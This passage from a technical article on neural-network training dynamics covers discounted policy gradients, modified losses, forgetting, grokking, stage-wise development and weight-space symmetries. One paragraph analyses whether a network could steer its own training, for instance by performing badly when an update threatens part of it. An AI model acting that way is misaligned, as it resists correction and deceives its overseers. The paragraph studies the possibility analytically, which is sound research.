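Small changes to the update can remove the objective. With discounting, the correct gradient multiplies the contribution of the decision at time t by γᵗ. Many programs leave this factor out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, apply the symmetry test to the result. In their example, a first decision leads to a second with probability σ(θ₁), and the second earns a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The common update is

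(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂))

The two cross derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1. The effect here is mild, because omitting γ only speeds up the second weight relative to the first.

In a more serious example from Nota and Thomas, one weight controls the choice in every state, and the program ignores all future rewards (γ = 0). The update steadily moves the policy toward always taking the second action, which gives the worst possible return both with discounting (−1) and without it (−99). Always taking the first action would earn 1 and 99, respectively. Nota and Thomas built this example to show that such a failure is possible, and it does not measure how often practical algorithms fail. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted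 return.

### Modified losses for small steps

Even gradient descent on a single loss does not follow that loss's gradient flow exactly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, look for a second loss whose flow passes closer to the actual steps. Their method, *backward error analysis*, adds an unknown correction ηf₁ to the flow's direction −∇L. Following the corrected flow for a time η leads to

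θ − η∇L + η²(f₁ + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³

Gradient descent has no η² term, so f₁ must be −½H∇L. Because H is symmetric, this equals −¼∇‖∇L‖², and the corrected flow descends the *modified loss*

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The error per step falls from order η² to order η³. As *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) stresses, the extra term describes the difference between a gradient step and the flow, and the step itself is still exactly −η∇L.

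For the loss L = (uv − 1)²/2, the modified loss is L · (1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)). It has the same minima as L but penalizes large weights until training reaches one. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates led such a model to minima with smaller weights, which are also flatter. This tendency appears without oscillation, even when every nearby minimum is stable.

The one-weight valley with S = 10 shows where the approximation breaks down. The entries are the factors that multiply x over one step:

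| η | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 0.25 | −1.500 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At a step size of 0.25, gradient descent diverges, while the modified loss predicts faster convergence than before. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, explain that gradient descent can jump over the minimum, but a flow along the real line stops there. Their *principal flow* reproduces the jump by using complex numbers, but it generally has no real-valued loss. More accurate corrections also usually fail the symmetry test, because the next term in the series contains H²∇L, which is usually not a gradient. The modified loss is therefore a first correction for short steps, and adding more terms does not generally produce a better loss.

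Later work extended the method to minibatch training, in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), and to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023). In games it gives a mixed result. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, derive a modified loss for each player when the two have opposed losses and update simultaneously. In the xy game, these are

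for x: xy + (η/4)(y² − x²)
for y: −xy + (η/4)(x² − y²)

The terms −ηx²/4 and −ηy²/4 reward each player for moving away from zero. They predict that the distance doubles in about 139 steps at η = 0.1, matching the exact calculation. Each player now has a scalar description, but there is still no single loss for both.

In experiments with GANs on CIFAR-10, Rosca and colleagues added penalties that cancel the terms through which each network raises the other's gradient. Simultaneous SGD then reached the same peak image quality as Adam, though it needed more steps and varied more between runs. The penalties did not help at every learning rate. With a popular alternative loss for the generator, the order of updates made little difference, so the strength of the effect depends on the game.

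For general games, the correction for a single player may fail the symmetry test, and then no fixed modified loss exists even to first order in η. In *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) evaluate part of the correction at the weights where the step began. This makes the correction a gradient, but the resulting loss is valid only for that step.

### One objective after another

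Training often proceeds in stages, each with its own loss. Within a stage the weights may descend an ordinary loss, but the order of the stages affects where they end. Take one gradient step on loss A and then one on loss B, and compare the result with the reverse order. If g and H are the gradients and Hessians at the start, the difference is

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³

The expression in parentheses is called a *Lie bracket*. For example, let the loss A be (x − 1)²/2 and the loss B be (x + 1)², with the weight starting at x = 0 and η = 0.1. A step on A followed by a step on B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.12. The reverse order moves it to −0.2 and then to −0.08. The difference between the two final weights is much larger when each stage has many steps, because the weight ends near the minimum of whichever loss came last.

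Alternating gradient steps on two losses, A and B, does not always descend their sum. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* (Dherin, 2023) shows that two successive steps descend a modified version of A + B, with an added term proportional to the Lie bracket of their gradients. If A and B are quadratic with Hessians H_A and H_B, the Jacobian of the bracket is H_B H_A − H_A H_B. This matrix is antisymmetric, so the bracket is a gradient only if the matrix is zero, which means that the two Hessians share an eigenbasis.

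Dherin conjectured that the bracket is linked to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills as a network learns new ones. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested this on networks with up to about 270,000 weights that learned pairs of image-sorting tasks. The rank correlation between the amount of forgetting and the difference between the two training orders was 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong concedes that this is nearly true by construction, since a network ends near its best performance on whichever task it learns last.

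Predicting the forgetting from the first 20 steps of the second task is a harder test. Kwapong estimated the bracket without the old data, using a stored gradient and 20 stored curvature directions. When forgetting was slow, the estimate ranked the runs with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard measure of how far important weights have moved. When forgetting was fast, the standard measure did as well or better, because the weights soon left the region that the stored gradient and curvature described. The bracket also failed when the network had only half learned the first task. These were small networks trained with plain SGD, so it remains open whether the bracket can predict what a language model forgets between pretraining and later stages.

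### Models that influence their own training

Some AI safety researchers have asked whether a network could steer its own training, for instance by performing badly whenever an update threatens some part of it. With fixed data and a fixed objective, the loss is a single function on weight space, and changing the weights does not change that function. To steer its training, the network would have to sit at a local minimum, prevent training from converging, or cause the loss function to change, as when its outputs end up in later training data. Anyone arguing for or against the possibility has to specify which case they mean. For update rules that descend no single loss, the first case is an attracting state of the update map instead of a local minimum. Data that depends on the policy does not by itself make the objective change, since the expected return in a fixed environment is a fixed function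 of the weights. These distinctions don't settle whether such weights exist in realistic networks or whether training would reach them.

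## What loss curves and weight trajectories leave out

A loss curve reduces millions or billions of weights to one number per step. Two networks with the same loss can answer questions differently, and a network can change a great deal internally while its loss stays almost flat. The path through weight space is more detailed, but networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

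### Progress during a flat loss

*Grokking* is a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with full batches, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

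By taking the finished network apart, they found the method it uses. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer every cosine is 1. One frequency would hardly separate the right answer from some wrong ones, since the cosine at k = 14 is still 0.998 for an answer that is off by 8. With equal weights, though, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and only 1.4 for that wrong one. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, the loss fell by 70%.

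They then computed two new losses at earlier checkpoints. The *restricted loss* uses only the five key frequencies in the output, and the *excluded loss* uses everything else. When the excluded loss rises on the training data, the network is depending more on the key frequencies.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
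| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The training and test losses both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network built the method that later solved the task. Test accuracy jumped afterward, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers. The sum of squared weights fell throughout the flat stretch, so a plot of the weights would have shown that the network was changing but not what it was learning. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the network did not grok.

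Nobody could have plotted the restricted loss during the original run, because its frequencies are chosen by analyzing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes working back from the finished network as the usual procedure for such progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also have no general way to predict when the jump will occur.

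In their runs the training loss was near zero, so it had little room to fall. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen at a loss well above zero. Cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence as well as on which answer it ranks most likely. With 31 possible answers, a network that always assigns probability 0.22 to the right answer and 0.026 to each of the others is always correct, yet its loss is 1.5.

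In one study, 20 networks with one hidden layer were trained on addition modulo 31. The update rule combined weight decay with steps of fixed length, so the weights could keep moving however small the gradient got. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window chosen before the runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every network and all training answers stayed correct. Over the same steps, accuracy on pairs not used in training rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

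The researchers also tested at intervals whether the hidden layer already contained the solution, by fitting a separate output layer to its activations on the training pairs. They never installed this layer in the network. The separate layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs at step 6,500, while the network's own output layer did not do so until step 9,631 or later. The hidden features were therefore usable thousands of steps before the network used them well.

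Whether the loss stays flat while a network learns to generalize depends on the settings, which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose in earlier trial runs. When deeper networks were trained with an ordinary normalized gradient instead, they still generalized, but their loss fell as they did so. The experiments show that a network can learn rapidly while its loss stays flat, but not how often this happens.

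### Stages of development

A measure that requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism would be more useful during training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use one such measure, the *local learning coefficient*, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. For a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is the coefficient.

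For the bowl (x² + y²)/2, the low-loss weights fill a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For (uv − 1)²/2 near (1, 1), they fill a strip along the curve of minima with width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For x⁴, λ is 1/4. A lower λ means the weights have more freedom to move without raising the loss. The curvature at the minimum is zero for both x⁴ and a completely flat direction, so the Hessian cannot distinguish them.

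To estimate λ for a real network, Hoogland and colleagues start from its current weights and take many noisy gradient steps, with a pull back toward the start. The less the loss rises on average, the lower the estimate. They marked a stage boundary wherever the estimate leveled off during training, and then looked for changes in the network. A language model with about 3 million weights went through these stages:

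| Steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and begins to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | *Induction heads* complete a circuit that continues patterns seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

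The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Large inputs were rare in the data, so the loss still fell and did not show this decline. The sharpness and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues revealed only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

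Hoogland and colleagues link the local learning coefficient, λ, to changes in the network because the two change at around the same time. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they leave it to later work to establish that changes in λ cause the changes in the network. The theory also defines λ only at a minimum, and most of their checkpoints are not at one. The boundaries they draw between stages of training depend on how they smooth the λ curve.

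### Equal loss, different answers

Large language models can also have the same loss but different abilities. Pretraining averages the losses of many data sources, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Nexus*. Suppose two sources have the losses (x − d)²/2 + c and (x + d)²/2 + c, where x is the weight. The average is lowest at x = 0, where it equals d²/2 + c. This is 0.5 if d = 1 and c = 0, and also if d = 0 and c = 0.5. In the first case the two losses are lowest at different weights, and in the second they are lowest at the same weight. For quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss on a new task of the same kind is lower when the sources' losses are lowest at the same weight.

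Ordinary training averages the gradients of several minibatches at the same weights. Nexus instead takes a small step on each batch in turn, using a copy of the model, and passes the total displacement to AdamW in place of the gradient. Because each step changes the weights at which Nexus computes the next gradient, the method favors, to second order, weights where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions.

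For a model with 3 billion weights, AdamW reached a pretraining loss of 1.606 and Nexus 1.602. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the AdamW model solved 44% and the Nexus model 59%. That 15-point gap is an extreme case, since average accuracy over eight tests rose only from 37.1% to 40.3%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by about three points. At 1 billion weights, the two losses were equal to three decimal places, and Nexus gained only 1.7 points on average.

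*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds similar exceptions among models that differ only in the weight decay used in pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually perform better downstream. But in three of five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently, and some with a lower loss performed worse than others with a higher one.

These results seem to conflict with *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which concludes that two models with similar losses on the same pretraining data will have similar test losses on many tasks, even if their architectures differ greatly. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things, and models with nearly equal test losses can still differ considerably in how many problems they solve. On GSM8K, the two 3-billion-weight models differed by only 0.032 in loss but by 15 points in accuracy.

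### The ghost of a fixed point

The loss can also stay flat because the weights have had almost no effect on it so far. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, analyze this in recurrent networks, which update an internal state repeatedly while they process a single input. Training is then one dynamical system that adjusts another. Their simplest model has one state variable κ and one trainable weight r:

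dκ/dt = r + κ²

When r is negative, the state has two fixed points, at κ = ±√(−r). A state that starts at zero settles at the lower one. As r rises to zero the two fixed points merge, and above zero they disappear. If r is slightly positive, the state still moves very slowly near κ = 0 and takes π/(2√r) to escape. Mathematicians call this slow region the *ghost* of the vanished fixed points.

The network must output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. It switches from 0 to 1 when the state escapes, so it needs a ghost that delays the state for exactly the right time. The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong:

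L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| if r is at least π²/(16T²), and L(r) = T otherwise

When T = 100, the best weight is r = 0.00025. At r = 1, the output switches almost immediately, and the loss is 98.4 with a slope of 0.8. Near the best weight, the slope is about 200,000. If r starts at 1 and follows gradient flow, the loss is still about 90 after 99.99% of the time needed to reach the minimum. The long plateau ends when r becomes small enough for the ghost to slow the state down.

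If r drops below 0.00006, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. The loss is then 100 and its slope is exactly zero, so training stops permanently. On a loss curve, this failure looks almost the same as the plateau before learning. Gradient descent does not settle at the minimum, because the loss has a kink there with a steep slope on both sides. At a learning rate above roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, a single step from the minimum can carry r into the region with zero slope. This learning-rate limit is proportional to 1/T⁵, where T is the delay, so doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller.

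Dinc and colleagues also found ghosts before sudden improvements in larger recurrent networks. Giving these networks more trainable directions or less confident outputs made training more stable. The simple learning-rate formula may not hold for these larger networks, because training can adjust the ghost in more than one way.

These fixed points belong to the network's internal state, so a search for stationary points in weight space would not find them. Other plateaus come from weight space. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviews research on networks with very small initial weights, where gradient descent passes near one saddle after another. The loss is flat near each saddle and drops sharply between them. Proofs exist only for particular cases, such as certain linear and two-layer networks. The oscillation at the edge of stability can also hide progress, as the central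 flow analysis showed.

### Rescaled weights and the dispute over sharpness

Weight trajectories can show large differences between networks that compute the same function. In the network with output uv, replacing (u, v) with (cu, v/c) leaves the output unchanged for any nonzero c. With c = 10, this takes the minimum (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), which is about 9 away, and raises the sharpness u² + v² from 2 to about 100. On the straight line between the two minima, the loss rises to 2.05. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

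*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this symmetry to challenge the popular idea that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. It shows how to turn any suitable ReLU network into an equivalent one at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. Both networks compute the same function, so they perform equally well on new data. Sharpness therefore cannot determine how well a network generalizes. Changing the coordinates that describe the weights can also alter the sharpness without changing the function.

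The argument refutes a claim about sharpness alone, but it doesn't rule out a correlation among the minima that training finds. It also doesn't apply to every measure of flatness. In the uv network, for example, the lowest sharpness that rescaling can reach is 2|uv|, which depends only on the output. Rescaling also leaves the local learning coefficient λ unchanged, at 1/2 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because it multiplies the volume of low-loss weights by a nearly constant factor and λ is the exponent.

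Sharpness still limits where gradient descent can settle. At η = 0.5, the earlier run from (1, 1.02) converged almost at once to the target output of 1. A run from the rescaled weights (10, 0.102) starts with the same output, 1.02, but its output falls to 0.02 after one step and jumps to 49 after the next. The runs differ because gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and rescaling changes those slopes.

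Rewriting the whole update rule in the new coordinates would leave the multipliers at each fixed point unchanged. Dinh and colleagues instead change the weights while ordinary gradient descent continues to use the original coordinates, so their result is consistent with the stability threshold of 2/η. A learning rate that rules out a sharp set of weights may still allow a flatter set that computes the same function.

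Training tends to favor flatter minima, but that doesn't show that flatness improves performance on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites considerable evidence in favor of flat minima, but also reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly. In those tasks, the sharpness comes from the shape of the boundary between the classes, and a function that needs an intricate boundary may have to be sharp to be correct.

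### Reordered units and sets that training cannot leave

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer with 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. Each order usually corresponds to a different point in weight space, so two runs that learn the same function can end far apart.

Symmetries also restrict how the weights move. On the loss (uv − 1)²/2, with error e = uv − 1, gradient flow changes u at the rate −ev and v at the rate −eu, so u² − v² changes at the rate −2euv + 2euv = 0. This difference is a *conserved quantity*, and its starting value determines which minimum the flow reaches. At (2, 0), the difference is 4, so the flow from there ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.47.

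Finite steps break this conservation law. One step of gradient descent gives

u(t+1)² − v(t+1)² = (1 − η²e²)(u(t)² − v(t)²)

At η = 0.5, a run from (2, 0) first moves to (2, 1), where the difference is 3, and then to (1.5, 0), where it is 2.25. It converges to (1.46, 0.68), where the difference is 1.68 and the sharpness is only 2.6. The finite steps make the minimum that gradient flow reaches unstable at this learning rate, and they also take the run to a flatter minimum. At η = 0.01, the final difference is about 3.995, so the law holds almost exactly.

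Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, look for every set of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data and the loss. One of their examples is a network with two hidden units:

F(x) = a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x)

If two units have the same weights (a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂), they get the same gradient on every example. They therefore stay identical throughout training, and the network can compute only what a network with one unit can. Units that start out different also stay different, so a run can bring them close to identical but cannot make them identical in finite time.

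The gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output on the training inputs. In their general method, Zhao and colleagues therefore consider all the points the weights could reach by moving forward or backward along the output gradients for any possible inputs, in any order. They call this set an *orbit*. A set of points in weight space traps gradient flow for all data and losses exactly when it is made up of whole orbits.

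In typical two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, all the trapping sets provably come from symmetries. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't smooth, and no complete list of trapping sets is known for deeper networks. Typical models that are linear in their weights have no trapping set except the whole weight space.

Like gradient flow, gradient descent with finite steps keeps identical units identical, because it gives them equal updates, but it changes u² − v², which gradient flow conserves. Random initialization almost never makes two units identical. Weight settings with identical units matter for real runs mainly because units often become nearly aligned during training, and the network then behaves like a narrower one.

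### Runs that end early

Convergence theorems usually let the number of steps go to infinity. A real run ends when the budget runs out, and its learning rate and data change during training. Farid lists this mismatch among the weak points of the dynamical analogy. When the update map changes at every step, a fixed point of one map need not be a fixed point of the next, and an attractor of the map at step 1,000 has little meaning if training uses that map only once.

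Comparing time scales can indicate whether a limit is relevant to a training run. With AdamW's form of weight decay, the weights are roughly an average of the updates over the last 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is now the decay coefficient. This time scale was 1,000 steps in the grokking experiment, which ran for 40,000. With η = 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, it is 50,000 steps. After a run of that length, decay has reduced the contribution of the initial weights to 37% of its original size, so a theorem about the eventual balance between decay and gradient steps may describe a state that the run never reaches.

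The stopping time can also change the conclusion. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped at epoch 5,000, their network would have appeared unable to generalize. By contrast, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan saw performance decline later in training when they trained two-block transformers on addition modulo 113. Accuracy on new pairs reached 99%, but 1,400 to 5,700 steps later the networks began to make mistakes on training pairs again. Six of the ten runs ended below 99%.

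People also intervene in training runs. When DeepSeek's engineers rolled a run back after a loss spike, they replaced the current training state with an older one, a decision the usual update formula does not include. A full description of such a run would need the saved checkpoints and the rule the engineers used to choose among them. If they restart after every spike, the remaining trajectory will look more stable than the update map is.

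Some theorems do not rely on limits. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that, for addition modulo any prime from 101 up, a sufficiently wide network can go from zero to perfect accuracy on pairs it was not trained on while its training loss varies by less than 0.45%. The result applies to a finite number of steps of the actual update rule, but it requires specially constructed initial weights and a carefully chosen training set. They do not prove that a run from random weights ever enters the region where the result holds.

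### Comparing functions and mechanisms

To find out whether two networks really differ, one can compare what they compute. The table shows which measures indicate a difference between a ReLU network and a copy of it that computes the same function:

| Measure | Copy with rescaled units | Copy with reordered units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the weights | Difference | Difference |
| Loss barrier | Difference | Difference |
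| Sharpness | Difference | No difference |
| Local learning coefficient, in theory | No difference | No difference |
| Outputs on the same inputs | No difference | No difference |

Comparing outputs takes no more work than ordinary testing, but it covers only the inputs included in the test. A test with typical inputs would have missed the regression transformer's decline on large ones. Comparing individual answers instead of total scores also helps, because two models with equal scores may succeed on different problems. Chen and colleagues found that, on GSM8K and a programming test, the Nexus model solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model had solved, so it had added to the same abilities.

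Kwok and colleagues also compared hidden layers, using a measure called Angular CKA. Such measures can reveal differences between networks that perform equally well. They do not depend on the order of the units, so two networks can have similar representations even if averaging their weights produces a network that performs badly.

Finding the mechanism gives the most specific information. Nanda and colleagues used it to explain why the addition network suddenly generalized, and they tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. But the analysis took a lot of manual work for a one-layer transformer, and its progress measures apply only to that task. Estimating the local learning coefficient is easier to automate, but it took about 200 GPU hours for the checkpoints of one 3-million-weight model. Using fewer samples reduced this to about two hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI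 chip. Researchers can use the estimate to tell when a network changed, but they still have to find out what changed.
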